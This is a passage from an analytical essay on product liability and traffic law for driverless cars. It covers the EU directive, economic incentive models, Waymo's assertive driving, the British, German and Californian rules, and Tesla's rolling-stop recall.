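The provision on difficult proof matters more to the choice between rules and learning. Under Recital 48, machine learning is among the kinds of complexity that can justify a presumption, and claimants shouldn't have to explain how an AI system works inside. In many US states, an opaque network makes the cyclist's case harder because the cyclist has to find a better design, but in Europe it can shift part of the burden of proof to the maker. The maker could then use a written rule in rebuttal, if the rule was a good one.

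Makers also remain responsible for changes they make after release. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at release, but Article 11(2) removes this defence for software and updates within the maker's control. Under recital 40, a large enough update counts as putting the modified product into service on the day of the change. Some cars already on the road could therefore come under the new rules after an update.

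Recalls count as evidence under Article 7, but according to recital 34 they shouldn't create a presumption of defect. A better update also doesn't by itself prove that the previous version was defective. Under recital 17, a product that relies on an internet connection could be defective if losing that connection makes it unsafe. This might apply to a car that stops on a railway crossing because it can't reach its remote assistants.

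Article 11(1)(e) might protect makers in unforeseeable situations. It exempts a company from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within the company's control. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company's own engineers knew. The defence would almost certainly fail for a stalled truck, since researchers have been publishing tests of this manoeuvre for years. It is more plausible for an obscure failure inside a network, but a court might reply that everyone knew networks could fail in obscure ways. Courts have yet to decide between these views.

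### National laws

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the Product Liability Directive into effect, and many looked likely to be late. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

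Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the rules apply from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A cyclist hit in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a time, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

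National versions of the directive will also differ. States may drop the defence for undiscoverable defects. Finland's draft does so, while Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands are among the states that chose to keep it (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden use milder wording for how much difficulty a claimant must face before the court presumes a defect. The directive doesn't clearly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether the milder wording is valid. If it is, a cyclist hit by a car with a learned planner would have an easier case in Finland than in Germany.

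## Whether liability makes manufacturers prefer predictable behaviour

Manufacturers know the liability rules before a crash happens and can design their cars to suit them. If passing a stalled truck exposes a manufacturer to more expensive claims than waiting does, it has a financial reason to make its cars wait, even if nearly everyone on the street would prefer them to pass. This is a good argument, but Waymo's cars now go round stopped trucks.

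### Programming for expected liability

In an 1897 essay, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid paying damages or going to prison. Casey (2017) applies this idea to driverless cars in *Amoral Machines*. He expects profit-maximising companies to program their cars to reduce the harm that courts make them pay for, and to have no financial reason to reduce any other harm.

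In his main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. A driverless car can hit them, or swerve so hard that it overturns and injures its one passenger. If the company must pay for every injury its car causes, swerving is cheaper, because it leads to one payout instead of five. But if the law bars claims by people whose own carelessness contributed to the crash, the company owes the teenagers nothing, and hitting them is cheaper.

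Few US states still have such a bar. If the law instead reduces each award in proportion to the victim's fault, and all the injuries are equally serious, the teenagers would have to be more than 80% to blame before hitting them became cheaper. The example is extreme, but it shows how changing the law could change what a company wants its cars to do.

Tesla tied Autopilot's speed closely to the legal limit, although a slightly different speed might have been safer on some roads. Casey takes this as an everyday example of putting profit before ethics. It is weak evidence, since an engineer who cared only about safety might also have started from the speed limit.

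His conclusion is fairly hopeful, because voters can change the law until the cheapest behaviour is also the best. He does not say that companies will always prefer cautious or rule-abiding cars. They will do so only if crossing the line costs the company more than the harm it does, or if waiting costs it less than the delay it causes.

### Why crossing looks worse in court

Both conditions are plausible. If a driverless car hits somebody while crossing a solid line, its logs will probably show that it detected the line and crossed it anyway. A human driver can say they made a hasty mistake, but the company chose or approved the behaviour months earlier. Every car in the fleet may do the same thing in the same circumstances, so the evidence from one lawsuit can help the next claimant.

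Hindsight also puts the company at a disadvantage in court. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, point out that engineers could make an almost unlimited number of small safety improvements before a crash, and few look essential. After the crash, it is easy to see which improvement would have prevented the injury. An expert can tell the jury that the company should have thought of it, and its cost looks trivial compared with a death. Marchant and Lindor expect manufacturers to lose this argument almost every time.

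A good overall safety record may not help a manufacturer much in court. In the 1990s, General Motors faced lawsuits over pickup trucks with fuel tanks mounted outside the frame. It argued that the trucks were at least as safe overall as most vehicles. A Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages in one case, although an appeal court later ordered a new trial. Marchant and Lindor also cite research on "betrayal aversion", the strong anger people feel when a product meant to protect them causes harm. A robotaxi company that advertises its safety record could face a lot of this anger.

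Needless waiting by driverless cars produces almost no lawsuits. Many people lose a few minutes each, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over so short a delay, even if courts awarded damages for it.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose crossing the line to pass the truck carries a 1 in 10 million chance of an injury that leads to a $5 million claim. The expected claim is $0.50. Punitive damages, a possible recall and the risk of losing a permit multiply the company's expected cost by four, to $2.00.

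If the car waits, it delays its one passenger and four people in the vehicles behind by four minutes. If their time is worth $24 an hour, each person loses $1.60, so the delay costs $8.00 in all. The company bears only its own passenger's $1.60, through refunds and lost business.

The company therefore makes the car wait, which saves it 40 cents. Society as a whole would be better off if the car crossed, because that would replace an $8.00 delay with $0.50 of expected injury. The other $1.50 of the company's cost of crossing is a penalty, not additional harm. If the fleet meets 100,000 such trucks a year, waiting saves the company $40,000 but costs society $750,000 overall.

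In general, the company prefers crossing if

m × p × L < s × D

- p is the chance of an injury from crossing, and L is the size of the claim.
- m is the multiplier for punitive damages, recalls and permits.
- D is the cost of the delay to everybody, and s is the share that the company bears.

Crossing is better for everyone together if p × L < D. With m = 4 and s = 0.2, the company prefers crossing only if the expected claim is below 0.2 / 4 = 5% of the cost of the delay. Crossing therefore has to be twenty times safer for the company to prefer it than for everyone together to benefit.

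The multiplier determines the choice if the other figures stay the same:

| Multiplier | Company's cost of crossing | Company's cost of waiting | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $1.60 | Cross |
| 2 | $1.00 | $1.60 | Cross |
| 3.2 | $1.60 | $1.60 | Either |
| 4 | $2.00 | $1.60 | Wait |
| 10 | $5.00 | $1.60 | Wait |

With a multiplier of four, the company prefers crossing only if it expects the truck to stay for more than five minutes, whereas crossing is better for everyone together if the wait will exceed 15 seconds. The company has even less reason to let an empty robotaxi cross, because waiting loses it only the car's earning time.

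A company might make its cars wait even if it had no exaggerated fear of juries. The earlier example of the cyclist assumed five injury crashes per million passes, at $1 million each, or $5.00 a pass. At that level of risk, crossing would still save $3.00 when everyone's costs are counted, but the company would choose waiting even with a multiplier of one because it doesn't pay for the delay to the people behind its car.

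Casey acknowledges that insurance, media backlash, legal uncertainty and ordinary incompetence complicate his account, but thinks their effect is marginal. That may be true when the choice is between one payout and five. But when the car is behind the truck, the two options differ by 40 cents, so any of these complications could reverse the company's choice.

### Waiting is a design choice too

Making the car wait is also someone's decision, so a lawyer can attack it. Hindsight also puts a company at a disadvantage when its car did too little. Marchant and Lindor describe a case in which a General Motors vehicle's passenger airbag failed to inflate in a collision with a lorry. The regulator didn't require passenger airbags at the time, but a jury found the airbags defective and awarded the injured woman and her family $18.5 million.

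Following a planned procedure is no defence if the procedure injures somebody, as Cruise found when its robotaxi dragged a woman while pulling over. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has to work out which behaviour will lead to fewer and smaller claims, rather than just program its cars to follow the rules.

The company probably still prefers to wait behind the truck. Suppose a four-minute wait carries a 1 in 10 million chance that an inattentive driver hits the stationary car and causes a $1 million injury. The expected harm is $0.10. If the company pays a fifth of it, waiting costs the company $1.62 instead of $1.60, which is too small a difference to change its choice. Injury claims alone would make the company prefer crossing only if waiting were far more dangerous, as it might be if the truck were on the far side of a blind bend.

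### Paying for harm whether or not the car kept the rules

Many economists would make manufacturers pay for the harm their cars cause, to avoid arguments over whether a design is good or bad. This is a purer form of strict liability than current US law, which generally requires a defect.

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains the appeal of making manufacturers pay for every injury, regardless of fault. A court that judges fault can only enforce precautions it knows about and understands. It may struggle to decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how much testing a new material needs. A manufacturer that pays for every injury has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones no judge has heard of. Because it pays regardless of fault, it can't reduce what it owes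 by showing that its car obeyed a rule.

If this kind of liability replaced punitive damages and every other penalty in the truck example, crossing would cost the company $0.50. Waiting would cost $1.70, since the company would also pay the full $0.10 for expected rear-end injuries. The company would now choose to cross. Almost all of the change comes from removing the multiplier, and very little from making the company pay for injuries caused by waiting.

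Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule that deals more directly with unforeseen situations. A robot's manufacturer would pay for an accident whenever the human operator and the victim had both taken proper care, whether or not the robot had a defect. The rule covers accidents in which a robot behaves badly in circumstances nobody foresaw, so the manufacturer could not use the lack of foresight as a defence.

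They use a simple model to show how this affects research. Let r be the manufacturer's spending on safety research, and let A / r be the expected cost of accidents, where A depends on how much people use the robots, how careful they are and how bad each accident is. The manufacturer then minimises

total cost = r + A / r

The best level of spending is the square root of A. If A is 100 and money is in millions of dollars, the manufacturer spends $10 million on research and accidents cost another $10 million. Spending only $5 million would raise the cost of accidents to $20 million, and the total from $20 million to $25 million. A manufacturer that didn't have to pay for accidents would count only its research costs, so it would prefer spending $5 million to spending $10 million.

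Guerra and colleagues leave fully self-directed robots out of their analysis, so applying the rule to a robotaxi takes some guesswork. A robotaxi has no human operator, so the company would presumably pay for a crash unless the victim had been careless. Under the rule, the texting driver might still have to pay for a rear-end crash, which would preserve some of the advantage of waiting.

Shavell also uses his model to show that strict manufacturer liability can fail to increase the incentive for safety. Suppose two driverless cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. Without liability, each owner bears their own loss and so has some reason to buy a safe car. Under strict manufacturer liability, each manufacturer pays the other car's owner $25,000 and passes the cost on to its own customers. Each owner is compensated but pays $25,000 through the price of using the car. Either way, an owner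 bears half of the $50,000 total, so the incentive for safety is the same.

Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state. An owner would then bear their own $25,000 loss directly and the other $25,000 through the price of the car. The problem is smaller when one side causes most of the harm and the other suffers most of it, as when a car hits a cyclist. Shavell thinks ordinary strict liability, with a defence if the victim was careless, may give tolerably good incentives for such accidents.

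Neither model includes the time lost by people stuck behind a stationary car. Making companies pay for every injury could remove the extra penalty for crossing, but they still would not pay for the delay. They could also respond by driving less, since strict liability affects how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it, as Wagner notes in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*. A robotaxi company might therefore keep its cars off streets where delivery trucks often block the lane, and never have to teach them to pass.

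Geistfeld's proposed fleet-wide standard would also weaken the case for waiting. At the risk assumed in the truck example, 100,000 passes a year would injure one person a century, far too rarely to affect whether the fleet is twice as safe as conventional vehicles. A company that met the standard would have little to fear from passing, apart from regulators and bad publicity. But the standard doesn't count delay either, so the company would need some other reason to avoid delaying the people behind.

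### What economic models can say about improvisation

Economists disagree about which liability rule would produce safer driverless cars. In *Smart Products*, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) modelled a single company that decides how much to invest in safety, when to start selling and what to charge. They fitted the model to the US car market. In the model, strict liability raised safety in the long run, but it reduced early investment in safety and slowed the spread of driverless cars. Negligence-based liability encouraged early investment without harming long-term safety.

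De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, strict liability led to more efficient safety research and helped driverless cars spread. One likely reason for the difference is that they also applied strict liability to human drivers, which makes driverless cars more attractive because people can escape that liability by buying one.

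In both models, safety is a single quantity that a company can buy more or less of. A car that is safe because it waits counts the same as one that is safe because it passes well. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) have good reason to say that liability rules influence which kind of technology prevails, but we can't use these models to predict whether cars that improvise will prevail.

*When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, addresses the question more directly, using agency theory, the study of how one party can get another to act in its interests. An employer can reward a worker for following instructions or for getting results. Instructions work well when the employer can specify the right behaviour in advance. Rewards for results work better when success is easy to measure but the behaviour is hard to specify. By analogy, engineers can write a rule for stopping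 at a stop sign, but for merging into traffic they may do better to train the car on outcomes.

Di and colleagues see a conflict between safety, which requires flexibility, and accountability, which is easier with strict rules and traceable decisions. When a car breaks a traffic law to avoid a crash, that decision needs an explanation even though it was the safe one.

Under negligence law, liability depends mostly on how the car behaved, while under strict liability in Shavell's sense, it depends only on what harm the car did. A company facing negligence claims should therefore care more about being able to show that its car followed an accepted rule.

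However, accepted rules can change. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that negligence-based product liability can lead carmakers to invest too much in safety if courts demand too much, or too little if courts rely on what the industry usually does. If every robotaxi waits behind trucks, the first company to let its cars pass takes a legal risk. Once the largest company does it routinely, its rivals can cite common practice in their defence.

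### Waymo's more assertive cars

In December 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that Waymo, the largest driverless-car company, had made its cars in San Francisco less timid. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive".

Ludwick gives an example similar to the stalled truck. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they also aren't supposed to obstruct traffic. A human driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to get past, and Ludwick says Waymo's cars now do the same.

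He gave commercial and practical reasons, saying that Waymo had needed the change to expand in San Francisco, especially given how busy the city gets, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. One regular passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, told Bindley that a Waymo car had once kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture. She stopped using the service for trips downtown, but returned once the cars became more agile. In the invented example, losing a passenger like her would raise the company's cost of waiting well above $1.60.

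Waymo says it wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Presumably it means predictable to the people around the car, who expect a driver to go round a stopped truck. The claim is less convincing at a pedestrian crossing. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car creep forward before a person had finished crossing. Another pedestrian told Bindley that a car had startled him by accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it.

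Other changes are harder to defend as common sense. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Bindley also saw a Waymo car change lanes without signalling. Neither manoeuvre was obviously meant to get past an obstruction, and both may have been mistakes. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents, but said Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road.

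Waymo's decision to let its cars cross the centre line to pass a blocked lane is strong evidence against the claim that liability stops companies from allowing this, but weaker evidence against the claim that companies want behaviour their engineers can predict. A car that crosses only when the oncoming lane is clear for a fixed distance breaks a traffic rule, but its engineers can still predict what it will do and defend it in court. Ludwick didn't explain whether Waymo wrote an exception for blocked lanes or trained the cars to pass, so it is unclear from his account how much predictability the company gave up.

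Waymo may also be unusual because it has a wealthy parent company and a low injury rate that would help it explain a rare crash to a jury. A smaller company might not survive one large verdict, so it could reasonably decide to make its cars wait.

### Recalls, permits and publicity

Even when a company chooses caution, fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason. The multiplier in the truck example combined punitive damages with the risk of a recall or a lost permit, so it does not show how much punitive damages alone could contribute.

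In the Florida verdict against Tesla, punitive damages were 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. If juries added that much in one claim out of ten, the average multiplier would be 1 + 0.1 × 4.7, or about 1.5. Juries would have to add it in nearly half of all claims for the multiplier to reach 3.2, the point at which the company starts to prefer waiting. Punitive damages are much rarer than that in ordinary injury cases, so lawsuits alone probably wouldn't stop the company from choosing to cross.

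Losing permission to drive could cost a company much more. Suppose it has 4,000 robotaxis that each earn $200 a day. A month's suspension would cost it $24 million in revenue, almost five times the $5 million claim. If juries award punitive damages in a tenth of claims, the multiplier exceeds 3.2 when an injury has more than about a one-in-three chance of causing such a suspension. These figures are invented too, but they show how a regulator's suspension could matter more than a jury's award.

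Regulators can also act before anyone has a claim, as California did when it took Waymo's cars off its freeways. A recall doesn't require an injury either. When the fix is a software update, the recall filing may cost little, but reporters, regulators and future claimants can learn from it exactly what went wrong.

Some of these pressures discourage waiting. City officials can complain to the permit regulator about blocked streets, and reporters write about stranded robotaxis as readily as aggressive ones. The risk to its permits could therefore lead a company to make its cars more cautious around police and roadworks but more assertive behind delivery trucks.

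Publicity can change what a company says within days. Casey recounts that in October 2016 the Mercedes-Benz executive Christoph von Hugo implied that the company's future driverless cars would save their occupants even if that meant killing pedestrians. After a public outcry, Mercedes-Benz said that he had been misquoted and that it aimed to protect all road users. Nobody had been hurt or had sued, because the cars didn't exist yet. The episode doesn't show whether the company changed its engineering.

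### Evidence about what companies want

There is little direct evidence that liability shapes how driverless cars behave. Much of what lawyers and economists have written concerns what a profit-seeking company ought to do, and few companies explain how they weigh legal risk when designing a planner.

Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, called manufacturers' worries about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment of driverless cars, and thought them justified. But a company worried about liability can delay its launch, buy insurance or raise prices without making its cars stick to the rules. Waymo has since put thousands of driverless cars on the road, so these worries have not stopped every company from deploying them.

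Volvo, Google and Mercedes said they would accept full liability, according to Axios' *A brave new world*. This suggests that they did not expect ruinous verdicts. But the promise also helps to reassure customers, and it adds little cost if courts would probably make the companies pay anyway.

Ludwick's explanation of the assertive cars is the most specific company statement about this choice. He talked about expansion and disruption and didn't mention lawsuits, which suggests that commercial pressure can outweigh legal caution. But this doesn't show that Waymo ignored the legal risk. A manager has good reason not to discuss liability with a reporter, since a claimant's lawyer could quote the answer in court.

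Securities filings aren't much more useful, because companies list product liability among many other risks, usually in general terms that would fit almost any planner. Insurers' data could reveal more if premiums rose when a company made its cars more assertive. Sellers predicted in *Robotaxi hooligans*, an article in the insurance press, that underwriters and claims handlers would watch Waymo's new driving style closely, but gave no figures for premiums or claims. The Swiss Re study of Waymo's claims covered an earlier period.

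In other industries, liability can affect what companies are willing to sell. Marchant and Lindor describe how Congress limited liability for childhood vaccines in 1986, amid concern that lawsuits would drive many suppliers out of business. This example is about whether companies stay in a market, so it is only weak evidence of whether they would choose a cautious design over a flexible one.

Researchers could test the idea by comparing how long the same company's cars wait behind stopped trucks in places with different liability rules. They would have to allow for differences in traffic law and local driving habits, and they would need data that companies don't normally publish. Internal documents from a lawsuit might answer the question for one company, for instance if they showed engineers proposing that a car pass a stopped truck and lawyers telling them to make it wait.

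## When a driverless car may lawfully depart from traffic rules

Differences in traffic law would complicate that comparison, because crossing a solid centre line to pass a stalled truck is legal in some places and an offence in others. Under rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if they need to and the road is clear. Florida lets drivers cross a no-passing line briefly and safely to avoid an obstruction. California's rule on double yellow lines and Germany's rule on solid lines have no such exception. Drivers in both places go round broken-down trucks anyway, and can usually expect the police to overlook it.

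Human drivers can therefore improvise partly because the law has written exceptions and partly because officers and prosecutors are lenient. Engineers can program a written exception into a car. Leniency is harder to use, because an officer or prosecutor decides afterwards whether to excuse one driver on one occasion, while a company has to decide in advance that every car it runs will break the rule.

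A car that goes through a red light because a police officer waves it on is obeying the law, so it needs no leniency. German traffic rules put an officer's signals above traffic lights, and a British driver who ignores an officer directing traffic commits an offence. The law is clear, but a driverless car may struggle to recognise the officer.

### Three questions in Britain

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission advise on law reform. In *Automated Vehicles* (2018), they asked the public whether a driverless car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. They chose these cases because human drivers do all three and the law is often vague about them.

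Driving on the pavement is an offence except to save a life, put out a fire or respond to a similar emergency. Courts have said little about what this exception covers, mainly because prosecutors bring only the cases they think appropriate. The Highway Code advises drivers to "avoid" mounting the kerb for an emergency vehicle but does not forbid it. For speeding, police guidelines recommend a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph where the limit is 30. A driverless car may also need to edge forward among pedestrians, because a car that always stops for them may never get out of a busy car park. In one trial, pedestrians deliberately blocked automated minibuses about once every three hours.

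According to the full analysis of responses, which the Scottish Law Commission published in 2019, 56% of the 124 people and organisations that discussed the pavement would let a car mount it to make way for an emergency vehicle, 52% to avoid a collision, and only 37% to keep traffic moving. Opinion on speeding was evenly split. Of the 125 who discussed pedestrians, about 60 strongly opposed letting a car edge through them and about 30 supported it, mostly with safeguards.

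The Law Commissions didn't settle any of the three questions in their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022). They concluded that nobody could write a digital rule book with a precise rule for every situation, because nobody can foresee them all. They thought it equally unrealistic to ask developers to prescribe a car's behaviour in advance for every scenario. Mobileye disagreed, and told them that its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model could serve as the basis for such a rule book.

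They recommended a forum in which government, developers and the public would work out how road rules should apply to driverless cars. The forum could not change the rules itself. Of the 75 respondents on this point, 71 supported the proposal and none opposed it, perhaps because it postponed the difficult decisions.

### The careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising driverless cars in Great Britain. To be authorised, a car must be able to travel "safely and legally". Section 1 defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car doesn't have to obey traffic rules perfectly to be authorised.

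The Act is stricter once a car has been authorised. Under section 8, a single infraction allows, but does not require, the transport secretary to change, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation without the company's consent. The Law Commissions had recommended that a regulator first ask the company how and why the infraction happened, so that penalties would not be automatic. Many of the people they consulted wanted sanctions to deal with patterns of incidents, according to their summary of responses, *Automated Vehicles* (2019).

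An infraction is anything the car does that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Section 44 of the Act adds that, when deciding whether there was an offence, one must assume that nothing can be proved about this imaginary person's state of mind. This could matter when a car drives onto the pavement to let an ambulance past. The emergency exception protects someone who drives there for the purpose of saving life, and a purpose is a state of mind, so on a literal reading the car might lose a defence that a human driver would have. But an 1835 law punishes only those who drive on a footpath "wilfully", and nobody could prove that about the imaginary driver either. The Act doesn't resolve this, so a regulator or court may have to.

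The safety standard is separate from the test of legality. The Act requires a statement of safety principles, written with the aim that driverless cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's draft, published in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at exactly that level, which is above that of average drivers.

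The first of the draft's ten principles is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code. The fifth is to be predictable, which includes behaving in a way that other road users understand, and the eighth is to detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. These principles can conflict, for example when an ambulance is stuck behind a car in a narrow street. People nearby may well expect the car to put two wheels on the kerb, which the first principle discourages.

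The tenth principle limits how far a company can defend its car's departures from traffic rules by citing what human drivers do. If the company uses data from human drivers to show that its car is safe, the data should represent drivers who are sober, attentive and "follow traffic rules". This sensibly excludes habitual speeders but, applied strictly, would also exclude a careful driver who mounts the kerb to let an ambulance pass.

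None of this was yet in operation in the summer of 2026. The part of the Act on authorisation was not in force in the official text current to 12 June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport secretary can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement.

The stalled truck should cause little trouble under these rules, because the car may legally cross the line if the road is clear. Waiting indefinitely would be hard to reconcile with the standard of a competent driver. Learners can fail the British driving test for undue hesitation. The case is harder if the truck has stopped in a street so narrow that the only way past is along the pavement. No life is at stake, so the emergency exception doesn't apply, and a car that takes that route gives the transport secretary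 grounds to suspend its authorisation.

### Germany's human supervisor

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving came into force on 28 July 2021. It allows driverless cars in approved operating areas, but a natural person must act as each car's "technical supervisor", as Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* explains. The car must be able to comply with traffic regulations on its own, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

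The Act deals directly with a car that can't go on legally. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires it to put itself into a minimal risk condition. Behind the stalled truck, this would work as follows:

1. The car stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, such as crossing the line at low speed, and sends data about the scene.
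3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it by and it wouldn't endanger traffic.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, which describes the draft bill, lists the supervisor's powers as approving manoeuvres, specifying them and deactivating the car. The supervisor doesn't steer it. Under the Act as passed, the car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people.

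The Act writes remote assistance into law. The car must propose the illegal manoeuvre but may not carry it out without a person's approval. A planner with an absolute ban on crossing solid lines would struggle to comply, because it could not propose crossing one. A hybrid planner that can generate the manoeuvre, mark it as illegal and hold it back fits the Act well, whether the proposal comes from rules or from training.

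Because a person must approve each departure, a company can't simply decide that its whole fleet will ignore a rule whenever that seems convenient. But the car has to wait for that approval. One truck may delay it by half a minute, but when a storm brings down trees across a city, requests will queue up as they did in San Francisco's power cut. The Act also doesn't expressly make an approved crossing lawful. It sets out when the supervisor should approve a manoeuvre that would otherwise break the rules, but not what happens if a police officer sees it.

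### California's notices to manufacturers

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket. In California, an officer writes a ticket for a moving violation to the driver, who signs a promise to appear in court. The car had no driver, and state law gave the officers no way to send the ticket to the company. They told Waymo what had happened and let the car go.

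California had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 to close this gap, but the law did not take effect until 1 July 2026. Officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer has to report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permits. The law attaches no fine to the notice, so its effect depends on how the department responds. The department can put pressure on a company without fines, for example by taking it off the state's freeways, as it did with Waymo in November.

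An officer who sees a driverless car cross a double yellow line to pass a truck can send a notice or ignore it, just as with a human driver. But the company can rely on this leniency less than a person can. A driver who is let off leaves no record, while a company whose cars cross the line every day may collect fifty notices for the same manoeuvre, which the department could reasonably treat as evidence of a policy.

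Waymo's argument that the ban on crossing a double yellow line competes with the duty not to obstruct traffic is also weaker in law than it sounds. California's rule against blocking traffic exempts a stop that safety or the law requires. A car stuck behind a truck has stopped because the only way round is illegal, so waiting appears to break neither rule, while crossing breaks one, even if it is the common-sense choice. The simplest solution would be an exception like Florida's, which would also help human drivers.

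### A rolling stop becomes a safety defect

American states write the traffic rules, but the federal regulator, NHTSA, can act against a vehicle whose design creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In 2022 it used that power against Tesla software that let cars roll through stop signs, a habit familiar to most American drivers.

Tesla gave some users of its "Full Self-Driving Beta", a driver-assistance system, an option that let the car roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. It could do this only if every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

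After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and use a software update to disable the feature that let them enter a junction without stopping. The reason given in the recall filing was that this may increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and Elon Musk insisted there had been no safety issue because, he said, the car went on only when the view was clear.

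A human driver might offer the same defence as Musk, and an officer might accept it at an empty junction, but it is weaker for software. If each recalled car had rolled through five stop signs a day (an invented figure), there would have been about 270,000 rolling stops daily, each depending on the system to notice any cyclist. Stop signs exist partly to protect people the driver has not noticed, and a car that stops only when it detects a hazard removes that protection whenever its perception fails.

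The federal test for a defect concerns risk, so the recall doesn't mean that every programmed breach of traffic law is a defect. Lawful driving can also fail the test. Waymo had to recall cars for entering floodwater, which isn't usually a traffic offence. For the stalled truck, the question would be whether crossing the centre line creates an unreasonable risk of a head-on collision. A company with a good record of such passes could defend them far better than Tesla could defend rolling stops, which saved users only a few seconds. None of Waymo's five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 concerned crossing a centre line to pass a stopped vehicle.

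### Holding machines to the letter

The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a road-safety group, gave the most thorough defence of strict obedience in the British consultation. It pointed out that the "10% plus 2" guideline reflects the limited accuracy of speed cameras and a policy of concentrating on serious offenders. The guideline sets out when police should act and doesn't give drivers permission to speed. Phil Goodwin, a professor of transport policy, added that tolerances allow for old speedometers and lapses of attention, neither of which would excuse speeding by a computer.

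Small speeding tolerances also make collisions more dangerous. A car at 35 mph has (35 / 30)² ≈ 1.36 times the kinetic energy it has at 30, so it would hit a pedestrian considerably harder. The passenger saves about 17 seconds a mile. Transport Systems Catapult, a British research centre, warned that manufacturers would compete to use the whole tolerance, which would then become the new limit.

These arguments hold for most of the rules that people break for convenience, but they are weaker where obeying the rule harms somebody else. For example, a car that stays off an empty pavement while an ambulance waits behind it delays the ambulance and benefits no one.

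Programmers can also disagree about what strict obedience requires. The 2018 consultation paper describes an American experiment in which a person drove for just over an hour, trying to keep to the speed limit. The experimenters then asked 52 programmers to write software that would count the violations in the recorded speeds. Some were told to apply the letter of the law and others its intent. The programs found between 0 and 932 offences in the same drive. Much of the variation came from how the programmers handled tolerances and how they decided when one offence ended and another began. A ban on obstructing traffic needs far more interpretation than a speed limit.

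### Giving machines the tolerance that people enjoy

Supporters of letting driverless cars depart from traffic rules often argue that it is unfair to forbid a car from doing what a sensible person may do, if the car can do it as safely. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, observed that the public already accepts a hierarchy of rules. For example, drivers may pull into a bus lane to let an ambulance pass. The rulebooks that Censi and colleagues proposed would write down such a hierarchy.

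Another argument, which Nyholm and Smids attribute to the engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, is that people don't treat traffic rules as absolute, so cars that do will neither fit into traffic nor win acceptance. Transport Canada similarly told the Law Commissions that differences in speed between vehicles can contribute to collisions. A car that keeps to the limit might therefore be at risk when the cars around it are speeding.

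This may be true on some roads, but acting on it would make the least law-abiding drivers the standard for everyone. Nyholm and Smids suggest that we instead consider using technology to make human driving more like a machine's. Speed limiters in ordinary cars would narrow the gap between human drivers and driverless cars without requiring any driverless car to break the law.

The most uncomfortable argument comes from Charles Fox, who applies game theory to encounters between cars and pedestrians. Suppose someone stepping in front of a car gains g by going first and loses L if the car hits them, which happens with probability p. Considering only their own interests, they step out whenever

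g > p × L

If pedestrians know the car will always stop, they always gain by stepping out in front of it. Fox concluded that a car must pose a small but credible threat to make progress.

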